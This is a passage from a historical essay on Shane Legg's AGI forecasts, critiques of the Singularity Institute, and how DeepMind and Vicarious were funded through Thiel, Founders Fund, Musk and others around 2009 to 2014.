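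Supporters argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than anything an ordinary charity could achieve. In the comments, Karnofsky said he held back because he saw this as a "Pascal's Mugging", a demand for investment based on a story with vast stakes and no usable estimate of its probability. Nick Beckstead, a commenter, replied that one can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it lies above some low threshold, which may be enough for the argument to work. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't put the institute's chance of success above any particular threshold.

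The 2011 interview left him unpersuaded. He observed that many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff pointed to Thiel and Tallinn. As a smaller sign of outside approval for their safety organisation, they mentioned that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community to work on capabilities and might soon hire another.

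Karnofsky in turn recommended something close to capability work. He argued that if the staff had rare insight into AGI, they should be able to turn it into products in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, which would bring in money and prove their competence. The staff replied that such knowledge could be dangerous, but he doubted that the risk outweighed the benefits. The institute's caution looks better in hindsight, because Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation.

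Karnofsky (2012) published his criticisms at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and Muehlhauser accepted many of them, especially those about the institute's past competence as an organisation. In December 2012 the institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The institute became MIRI a month later. Karnofsky's opinion changed more slowly. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he went on to lead, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and a further $7.7 million in 2020.

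## Shane Legg's path from reader to founder, 2000 to 2011

Shane Legg left better records than most people who credit a forecast with changing their career. While he was still an obscure researcher, he reviewed his predictions on a blog each year, explained how he had reached them, and argued with critics in the comments. Readers can therefore check some of his later statements against what he wrote before he became well known.

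### Webmind and a name for the field

Around 2000 Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was working for Ben Goertzel at Webmind (originally Intelligenesis). Goertzel wanted to build "real AI", his term for programs with general intelligence and autonomy. Most AI researchers worked on narrow problems, and Goertzel admitted in *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001) that real AI was "still basically the stuff of science fiction". Between 1997 and 2000 his team turned an incomplete mathematical design into a detailed software design and wrote much of the code. Webmind had as many as 130 employees, but it ran out of money when the dot-com bubble burst and closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel wrote about the bankruptcy in his essay *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001).

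In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg described DeepMind as "the first AGI company". Webmind had much the same aim ten years before DeepMind, but its founder had not settled on a name for it.

In about 2002, a year after Webmind closed, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he thought this too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he felt it lacked "a certain pizazz", but nobody offered anything better, and the book came out under that title in 2007. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks, but Goertzel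 learned of this only some years later.

Kurzweil's term for roughly the same thing was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because he thought its opposite, "weak AI", insulted the people who had built systems as good as Deep Blue. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" avoided both problems and gave scattered enthusiasts a name for their conferences. It did not make them respectable, and Legg wrote in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

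### Kurzweil's date and Yudkowsky's talk

Legg told Patel that, around 2001, reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* led him to his predicted date for AGI. The book convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades.

Legg reasoned that as computing power and data grow, algorithms that can use more of both become more valuable every year, which gives more people a reason to look for them. He thought it very likely that researchers would find such algorithms, which would make computers and data more valuable in turn and draw more investment into both. The trends then suggested that during the 2020s researchers could train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

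Legg's argument improves on the weakest part of Kurzweil's, which was when the software would arrive. Legg expected the software to follow the hardware because cheaper computing would increase the reward for finding it, though a larger reward does not guarantee that anyone will.

It is also unclear when Legg first reasoned this way. He gave this account in 2023, when companies were already training language models on trillions of words. His December 2009 forecast includes the growth of computing power but not the growth of data, and it relies much more on neuroscience. He may have had the data argument in mind in 2001 and left it out eight years later, or he may have remembered his early reasoning in a form that later events had made more impressive.

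TIME reported in a 2023 profile that Legg was a software engineer when he read Kurzweil and made his prediction, and that he took the prediction seriously enough to return to university to learn more about AI. He started a doctorate in 2003.

The journalist Keach Hagey gives more of the credit to Yudkowsky. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), she writes that a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 inspired Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, to take superintelligence seriously. Yudkowsky spoke that year at Goertzel's company, where Legg worked.

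These accounts are compatible. Yudkowsky could have convinced Legg that machines far more intelligent than people were possible and would matter enormously, and Kurzweil could then have told him when to expect them. The exact order is uncertain because Legg wrote in December 2009 that his prediction "for the last 10 years" had been 2025. Taken literally, this means he made the prediction before both the talk and the time he now remembers reading the book, but he was probably rounding.

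Legg was already working at a company that was trying to build AGI, so neither Kurzweil nor Yudkowsky needed to interest him in the goal, and their influence can explain only part of his career. The forecast seems to have turned his existing interest into a plan with a deadline. He may also have returned to university because Webmind collapsed in 2001, which would have sent many of its engineers looking for something new. Still, few unemployed software engineers choose a doctorate on the theory of superintelligent machines, and Legg's belief that such machines would arrive by the middle of his career helps explain his choice.

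### Machine Super Intelligence

Legg earned his doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, whom he later recruited to DeepMind. His 2008 thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize.

Legg wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine at all. He took intelligence to be the ability to do well in many different environments, where an environment is any task or world that gives an agent observations and rewards. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

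Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. An environment whose shortest description is 10 bits long has eight times the weight of one whose shortest description is 13 bits long. A machine like Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because it excels in one environment and earns next to nothing in the others.

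The definition has two drawbacks, which Legg discussed with Patel. Nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one. Changing the language changes the weights and may change which of two machines scores as more intelligent. Legg eventually decided that the natural standard was human intelligence in the sort of world people live in. By 2023 he was defining AGI by what people can typically do.

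Hutter had designed an ideal agent called AIXI, which is also impossible to run but shows what a perfect agent would do. It starts with a prediction method called Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. AIXI uses these predictions to search for the actions that will bring the most reward. Legg concluded that building an extremely good sequence predictor would solve much of the problem of AGI. The thesis also discussed testing intelligence by how well a machine compresses text or fills in missing words. Companies now train large language models on a very similar task, and Legg told Patel that recent progress was "very aligned" with what he had written.

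This theory gave Legg an idea of what to build, but he still depended on the growth of computing to estimate when it could be built.

### The forecast of December 2009

By the end of 2009 Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. He set out his forecast most fully in his 2009 review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*.

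Legg began with a graph of the speed of the world's fastest computer over the previous fifty years. People had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that the exponential growth could not last another decade. "Ha ha, told you so!" he wrote, and predicted that it would continue for another ten years, reaching about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. IBM was already discussing such a machine, based on the technology in a computer fifty times slower that was due in little more than a year. Even if growth slowed, Legg expected 10²⁰ operations a second before 2030, which would require speeds to double about every eighteen months. He also noticed that graphics cards, the chips that draw images for video games, could train some neural networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors.

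He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. His year among neuroscientists had made him optimistic about one half of this problem, reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The brain appeared to use a version that computer scientists already knew, temporal-difference learning, in which the learner adjusts its expectation of future reward whenever things turn out better or worse than expected. When Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's system within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked. He treated each such finding as a hint, because if the brain uses a method, at least one working design for general intelligence contains it, and a designer has fewer possibilities to search.

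The other half was the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which builds models of the world. Legg called this "the really tough nut to crack" and doubted that neuroscientists would be much help with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would solve the problem first, and that within ten years some descendant of the neural networks of the day would be powerful enough to serve as the cortex of an AGI.

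From all this he derived a probability distribution for when roughly human-level AGI would arrive. The most likely year was 2025. The mean was later, at 2028, because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90 percent confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

Carl Shulman, a researcher concerned with the risks of AI, objected in the comments to the 90 percent. He thought that most people with Legg's intelligence and knowledge of the subject would not give similar dates, and that Legg therefore needed a good explanation of why they had reached other conclusions. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about how it might help with AGI, and also thought about the growth of computing power. The handful he had asked gave roughly his estimates, although he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum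 of MIT, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and dismissed Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, as shaky and speculative.

Shulman had the stronger argument. A forecaster who counts only the experts who share his interests will find that they agree with him. Legg may have been right that neuroscience and machine learning were the fields to watch, which was a reason to set his central date earlier than other people's. But it did not justify leaving only a 10 percent chance for everything outside an eighteen-year window, on a question where nobody had a record of success. Legg's first reply to Tenenbaum's scepticism also suggests that he was afraid of the machine he expected, since the hope he expressed would otherwise be odd.

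A survey from the same year shows that his confidence was unusual even among enthusiasts. Baum and colleagues questioned 21 attendees of AGI-09, a conference for researchers working directly on AGI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answers gave a machine a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. AI Impacts notes that attendees of such a conference are probably more optimistic than other experts. Yet their 50 percent date of 2040 was later than the end of Legg's 90 percent range. Passing a Turing test and reaching human level are different milestones, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

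Baum and colleagues also asked what would happen if AGI research received an extra $100 billion (a typing error turned this into $1 billion on some of the forms). The forecast dates moved by only a few years. The attendees evidently believed that ideas were scarcer than money. If they were right, a forecast that attracted investors would bring AGI only slightly closer. But the companies that later made the fastest progress did so partly by spending far more on computing, so the attendees probably underestimated how much money would help.

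### The log-normal curve

On 31 December 2011 Legg announced that he was leaving his prediction unchanged. This time he gave it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, "under the assumption that nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. Its distribution rises quickly to a peak and then falls away in a long tail. The log-normal is a reasonable choice for a waiting time because, like a waiting time, a log-normal quantity is never negative and can turn out much larger than expected.

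The two numbers he gave are enough to recover the whole curve. Let the logarithm of the waiting time have mean m and standard deviation σ. Then

mode = e^(m − σ²)

median = e^m

mean = e^(m + σ²/2)

The mode is 13 years from the start of 2012, and the mean is 16. Dividing the mean by the mode removes m and leaves 16/13 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ² = ln(16/13)/1.5 = 0.2076/1.5 = 0.138, and σ is about 0.37. The formula for the mean then gives m = 2.70 and a median of 14.9 years, which falls at the very end of 2026. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.645σ), or 1.84, gives a 90 percent range of 8.1 to 27.5 years, or about 2020 to 2039.

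Legg did not specify a starting year for the curve, and a different one would change the spread. If the curve starts in 2000, roughly when he first made the prediction, the same mode and mean give a range of 2017 to 2042, and the median stays at 2027.

In another interview in 2011, he gave three dates instead of a curve. The table compares these dates with the curve and the AGI-09 survey.

| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
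|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 attendees, median answers for passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Legg's three dates, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Legg's log-normal curve, December 2011 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |

Legg's two forecasts give nearly the same central date for AGI but differ widely on the chance that it comes much later. His three dates left a 10 percent chance that AGI would come after 2050, while the curve leaves about half of one percent. He made both forecasts within a year and under much the same assumption that no disaster would intervene. This supports Shulman's complaint, because it suggests that Legg had a firm idea of the central date and a much vaguer one of how wrong he might be.

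In recent years he has usually put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. This matches the middle of his three dates but is slightly more cautious than the curve, on which the chance is 57 percent at the start of 2028 and 64 percent at the end.

### How the forecast has fared

Legg's first hardware prediction was nearly right. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test in 2022, two years later than he had expected. His prediction of 10²⁰ before 2030 looks much less likely to come true on the same test, since the fastest machine at the end of 2025 reached only about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. But AI companies train their models with less exact arithmetic than the test requires, and by that looser measure their largest clusters of chips had already passed 10²⁰.

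In the December 2011 post, Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, would have learned nearly all of these instead of having them programmed in, and would solve simple problems it had not seen before. By the end of 2019, researchers had built learned systems for each ability separately, but nobody had combined them all. The closest match came in 2022, when Legg's own company, DeepMind, introduced Gato. This single neural network could handle text and images, play video games and control a robot arm, but it had no hearing.

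He was also broadly right about the algorithms. Neural networks trained on data came to fill the role he had assigned to the cortex, well before neuroscientists could explain how the cortex itself works. But the kinds of network he named in 2009, such as deep belief networks, mostly fell out of use.

By Legg's own reckoning, 2025 passed without AGI. That December, he restated his forecast in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now distinguished minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from full AGI, which can do everything human minds can, including devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

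Whether this is the same forecast as before depends on what Legg had meant by AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, thinks Legg has made his target easier. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objects to a definition based on typical human performance, which he says "dramatically moves the goal posts" from one the two men had discussed the year before. The definition he objects to is close to the one Legg gave Patel in 2023. But nobody can now show exactly what Legg's original target was, because his 2009 forecast was for "roughly human level AGI" with no test specified. Legg himself remarked in 2011 that "human level" was a vague term, because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

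Legg has since proposed a test for AGI. A machine must pass a comprehensive set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to the system must search for months without finding a task on which it falls short. His critics could use this test instead of arguing about definitions. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did.

By any of these definitions, the forecast has held up far better than most people in the field expected. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had both thought him "pretty crazy". In 2023 both changed their minds and gave dates five to twenty years away.

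It is harder to say how much credit Legg deserves for judgement. In 2009 his mean estimate put AI 19 years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that 15 to 25 years away was the most common prediction. With so many predictions in that range, a few were bound to come close, and his attracts attention because he went on to found DeepMind. In his favour, he kept the same date for more than twenty years, while someone who always places AI two decades away has to keep moving the date. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 is not independent support, because Legg took the trend from Kurzweil.

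Legg also spent most of those years trying to bring about the event he had forecast. He helped found one of the leading laboratories in the field, and he concedes that it may have "sped things up a bit". When a forecast comes true partly through the forecaster's own work, that is rather good evidence that forecasts can affect what they predict, but poor evidence that he saw the future clearly.

### "Funding safe AGI"

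Legg feared AGI well before he founded a company to build it. In 2011 he called it his number one risk for the century, with an artificial disease a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

In "Funding safe AGI", an August 2009 blog post, Legg explained how he thought people should try to build AGI safely. As he understood it, the Singularity Institute's staff considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could build it safely. Legg thought that betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", meant almost certain failure. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress, and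 taking on new ones with new ideas. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. When one team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The institute wanted to settle the machine's goals before building it, while Legg favored the reverse order. He later described the difficulty as a "chicken and egg issue", because researchers could hardly make a human-level AI safe when they did not agree on what intelligence was or how such an AI would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. He also worried that a perfectly safe design would be useless if other people built AGI ten years earlier.

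The plan's drawback is that most of its money goes to capability work. Each team must show progress to keep its funding, so it has a reason to hurry and little reason to stop for safety, at least until one team is well ahead. The parent organisation must then recognise this lead, and the winning team must be willing to slow down just as it is about to succeed. Yudkowsky, who saw little hope in adding safety to somebody else's project shortly before a disaster, would have expected the plan to fail at this point. Background safety research also needs people willing to do it. Legg told Patel that DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, agreed only to a part-time role because he feared that dropping capability work would hurt his career.

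Everything therefore depends on how much time passes between serious progress and danger. In 2011 Legg thought the engineers who understood a human-level AGI would probably scale it up themselves before it began to improve itself, which would give them some time. But he said that self-improvement after that "could be very fast, could be impossible". Two months after publishing his proposal, he gave a lecture in which the time for safety work had run out.

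### The lectures of 2009

Legg spoke on Halloween 2009 to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of UKH+, a group interested in using technology to enhance humans. The technology writer David Wood attended and summarised the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009). Legg spent most of the talk on the state of research. He described a scaled-down version of Hutter's AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a form of Pac-Man without anyone programming in the best strategy, and was then learning draughts.

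Legg's last slide was called "the Halloween Scenario". He supposed that by the early 2020s ordinary desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like designs for AGI. Some would get promising results and gain access to the largest supercomputers, which would be a thousand times faster than the desktops. An algorithm that had been almost human on a small computer might suddenly become superintelligent on a large one, with unpredictable results. His final point was that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then.

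Wood considered two responses. Researchers could shift their effort from AGI to friendliness, but this would be very hard to arrange because they worked independently all over the world. People could also look for reasons to think AGI would take longer, but he considered this reckless given how fast the field seemed to be moving. Wood did not discuss founding an AGI company, which was a third response by Legg's reasoning in August.

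Legg also gave a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit that year. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis, a fellow researcher at University College London, and they bonded at a lecture on the dangers of AI. Hassabis had come to AGI by a different route, through computer games and neuroscience, and according to a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind quoted in a *Book review*, he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". He imagined an elite group of scientists working on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre, which was closer to the institute's single project than to Legg's competing teams. But both men took the lecture seriously, while most of their colleagues would have found its subject absurd. The following year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis.

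## How DeepMind was funded, 2010 to 2014

Hassabis and Legg wanted money for many years of research that would not soon lead to a product, and few investors in 2010 took AI seriously. The closest Hassabis had come to finding a real backer was David Gammon, a financier who saw something religious in AGI and described it as "finding God's algorithm". Sebastian Mallaby tells this story in his 2026 history of DeepMind, which he discussed with Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. The founders decided to approach Peter Thiel, who was already helping to fund the Singularity Institute and its Summit.

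### Reaching Thiel through the Summit

In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI companies, Hassabis says of his meeting with Thiel, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year" (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, and had himself once been the second-best player in the world under 14. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, reports that he spent the year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, and that his lecture there was "an alibi" for getting one minute with Thiel. Hassabis declined to speak to Hodson, who relied on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, but his later remark to the Times supports the claim that he prepared for a year. The plan must therefore date from about the summer of 2009, close to the start of his partnership with Legg.

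Legg's connection to Yudkowsky got the founders invited to Thiel's party. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), ABS News Service's fuller printing of the Times article, says that one of the founders had met Yudkowsky years earlier and that this connection got them speaking slots, which ensured the invitation. The article does not name the founder, but Yudkowsky had spoken at Legg's workplace in 2000, and a *Book review* of Mallaby's history credits Legg with taking Hassabis to the Summit and introducing him to Yudkowsky.

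Legg spoke about how to measure intelligence and Hassabis about how to build it. According to Hodson, Hassabis rejected two existing routes to AGI. Some researchers had tried to write down the rules of human thought, which he considered too subtle for that. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to examining a computer's transistors to learn how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed copying the brain's general methods of handling information, such as replaying experiences during sleep to draw general principles from them. His opening slide carried the name DeepMind, which the founders had not used in public before.

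At the party, Hassabis noticed a chessboard in the living room, and Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. Hassabis assumed many other guests would ask their host for money, so he talked about chess. He told Thiel there was a deep tension between the bishop and the knight because they have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day, and they pitched him in his kitchen.

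The Summit's programme confirms the two talks, and The Independent reported at the time on a reception in a San Francisco apartment borrowed from Thiel. The evidence for the chess conversation is weaker because it comes from accounts given years later, mainly by Hassabis.

### Thiel's decision, or Nosek's

Thiel had his own reasons to listen. Hodson reports that at the 2009 Summit he said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He had heard the institute's warnings for years and was funding some of them, but he was moved by the forecast's date, which he wanted to bring forward.

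Accounts differ on how quickly Thiel decided. In a 2017 talk quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), Hassabis recalled that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". Keach Hagey, whose article centres on Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky, writes that the investment came weeks later. Both could be right if Thiel agreed at once and the paperwork took longer. Thiel also had doubts about London. According to Hassabis, he had never invested outside the United States and thought a big technology company could be created only in Silicon Valley.

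Mallaby gives the deciding role to Luke Nosek, an early member of the PayPal team who had become one of the first partners at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. Nosek had pushed the firm to keep increasing its investment in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and by 2010 he was looking for another founder like Musk. He and Thiel both saw Hassabis as a founder who would never give up. Thiel kept his distance, but Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek was "the unbridled enthusiast who got Founders Fund across the line". When the other partners objected to the company being in London, Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings.

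The firm's rules helped DeepMind because one enthusiastic partner was enough to approve an investment. Most venture partnerships vote on investments, so a few doubters can block an unusual one. Thiel thought voting would produce a portfolio of companies nobody objected to, while the profits in venture capital come from a few improbable successes. He therefore let individual partners follow their own convictions.

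If Mallaby is right about Nosek, the singularity forecast mattered less to DeepMind's funding than the story of Thiel and Yudkowsky suggests. In his account, a shared belief in AGI got the founders into Thiel's house, but Nosek backed them because he liked extraordinary founders, much as he had backed a rocket company that had nothing to do with AI.

Accounts also differ on the sums. Metz and colleagues report that Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Hodson gives the same figure and says DeepMind raised £2 million in all. Mallaby says Founders Fund got half of the company for $2 million. If £1.4 million bought half, raising the remaining £600,000 at the same price would have left the founders with less than a third of the company. Perhaps the whole £2 million bought half and Mallaby gave the total in the wrong currency, in which case Thiel and his firm got about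 35 percent.

Hodson's figure for the eventual profit fits this reading better. He reports that early investors made a 5,000 percent return, which would turn £1.4 million into about £71 million, or 18 percent of the £400 million that Mallaby says Google paid. DeepMind held two more funding rounds before the sale. Thiel's stake would have shrunk from 35 percent to 18 if each round had diluted it by a bit over a quarter, which is ordinary. If he had started with 50 percent, each round would have had to dilute his stake by 40 percent.

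### The later money

As DeepMind sought more money, Nosek's partners at Founders Fund asked harder questions, especially whether there would ever be a product. This exasperated Hassabis, because he was proposing a technology that would transform or replace every product. Nosek kept assuring him of the firm's support and told him it would lead the next round. At the last minute, the firm declined to lead the third round, though it did invest some money.

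According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 for a different reason: he thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre to call DeepMind mainstream in 2012, but the complaint fits an investor who deliberately backed ideas that others rejected.

By then DeepMind had found other backers. Hassabis met Musk in 2012 at a conference that Thiel's firm organised. Nosek was the natural link between them, since he had championed both men's companies. Hassabis soon visited the SpaceX factory, and over lunch there Musk explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that Musk was silent for almost a minute,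 decided that Hassabis might be right, and promptly invested $5 million.

Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind, more than twice what Thiel's side had put in at the start. Isaacson says he did this "as a way to monitor what it was doing". Musk gave much the same reason in a television interview in June 2014, when he said he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology and not for the return. Hassabis's warning that AGI might destroy Musk's life's work had led him to fund a company that was trying to build it. The warning implied a forecast, because machines that were centuries away would have been no threat to a colony Musk hoped to start himself.

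Jaan Tallinn's part in the funding is often exaggerated. When someone wrote that he and Thiel had funded DeepMind, he replied that he had not taken part in the first round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

Some investors had no known tie to the Summit. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations, lists Horizons Ventures, the venture fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister among DeepMind's owners. The database is a weak source and gives no dates or sums for either investor.

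| Investor | Rounds or date | Reported money or stake | Route to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel and Founders Fund | First round, 2010, and later rounds | £1.4 million in the first round | The Summit |
| Musk | 2012 | $5 million | A conference of Thiel's firm |
| Tallinn | Second and third rounds | About 1 percent | A donor to the Singularity Institute from 2010; how he came to invest is a separate matter |
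| Horizons Ventures | Unknown | Unknown | No known link to the Summit |
| Banister | Unknown | Unknown | No known link to the Summit |

The Summit's direct effect was thus on the first round. Musk came to DeepMind through Thiel's business network, and probably would not have met Hassabis when he did if Founders Fund had turned the company down. Nobody has shown a similar connection for Li's fund.

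### A schedule and a hiring test

DeepMind used the forecast as a schedule. Topol, in *Sebastian Mallaby*, describes a 2010 mission statement to achieve superintelligence by 2030. Hodson quotes the better-known version, without a deadline, which was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

The date evidently came from Legg. Mallaby traces the founding of DeepMind to a 2009 lecture by Legg, which survives on video. In Mallaby's summary, Legg said that algorithms were improving, more data was online and computers were becoming more powerful, so superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The year is probably rounded from Legg's mean of 2028. His written forecast that December did not mention data, but if Mallaby has summarised the video accurately, Legg was already using the data argument before he founded the company.

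Growing computing power made a small company's plan look less absurd. If the power that a fixed sum buys doubles every eighteen months, it increases about ten thousand times in twenty years, or 13.3 doublings. A start-up with £2 million could not afford nearly the computing power that Legg and Kurzweil thought a brain used. But if the trend continued, it could work on algorithms with small machines and expect chipmakers to supply the necessary power later. Hassabis and the partners at Founders Fund talked past each other because he was asking them to wait for this trend, while they were asking what the company would sell in the meantime.

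Legg also used the forecast to choose staff. He told TIME that he often talked with job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could bring, to "see how they react to it". Many people found such talk "completely bonkers". He wanted to know how comfortable applicants were thinking beyond the current state of the art, which he considered important.

Applicants could pass this test without agreeing with the forecast, as long as they didn't find it ridiculous. But most researchers in 2010 did, so the test must have filtered out many of the people most likely to challenge Legg's dates. The test also served as a warning about what applicants were joining. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future. Like Musk when he invested, she took the job despite her worries.

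The filter weakened as the company grew. By 2023, an internal group that Legg had started for people interested in AGI had about 600 members, around a quarter of DeepMind's employees. Membership is an imprecise measure of belief, since some employees who expected AGI may not have joined.

Hassabis shared Legg's sense of the stakes. The company's first office, in Russell Square, was near the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Mallaby recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis pointed this out with pleasure because he saw DeepMind as the new Manhattan Project.

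### Vicarious and the fear of a race

Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, who founded the AGI company Vicarious in California in 2010, also spoke at a Summit and received money from Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Like DeepMind's founders, they looked to the brain for ideas, but they began with vision instead of games. In August 2012, Founders Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested $15 million in Vicarious, several times what DeepMind had raised in its first round.

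The news alarmed a reader of LessWrong, who started a discussion about how to stop an arms race. The reader imagined that the investment would lead to thirty projects of the same size over the next ten years, at a total cost of $450 million. If a third of the money paid for basic research into AGI capabilities, at about $100,000 per researcher per year, it would fund 1,500 researcher-years. Any project that showed apparent progress could then easily raise more. Investors seemed to understand how powerful AGI would be but not to think much about safety, so they would reward speed.

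One commenter replied that the sum was too small to matter. The field of AI probably had about 10,000 researchers and had already done perhaps 150,000 researcher-years of work. The imagined wave would add 1 percent to that. It could be decisive only if private projects were a hundred times more productive than academic ones, which the commenter found implausible. Someone else suggested that the same thing might happen as with nanotechnology funding, where projects meant to produce molecular robots had ended up doing chemistry.

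One proposal for preventing a race was that programmers could refuse to work on unsafe AGI, since they were in such demand that they would still find jobs. Another was that campaigners could make a reckless project a public relations disaster for its owners. Others wanted to help the "good guys" build AGI first, perhaps through an open-source project, which would have meant entering the race. A few commenters raised the possibility of sabotage, and one replied that any attempt by people connected with LessWrong or the institute to hinder research would be a catastrophe for the community.

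In another thread from about this time, a commenter with savings wanted a fund that would invest in relatively safe AGI projects, with the Singularity Institute rating their safety. This resembled Legg's 2009 plan. The commenter had noticed that leading figures at both DeepMind and Vicarious had given Summit talks and taken money from Thiel's group. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, asked what business model would attract investors to friendly AI and invited the commenter to get in touch. So by 2012 the institute's supporters could see that its conference was connected to the investments they feared, and some responded by proposing more investment in AGI.

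Vicarious had little effect on the race. It attracted attention in 2013 with a program that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, and later turned to robotics. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, bought it in 2022 for about $100 million. Vicarious had a Summit audience, Thiel's money and the same ambition as DeepMind, and it started with more money, so none of these can explain DeepMind's success. What the researchers at each company tried and whom they managed to hire mattered more.

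### The Atari result

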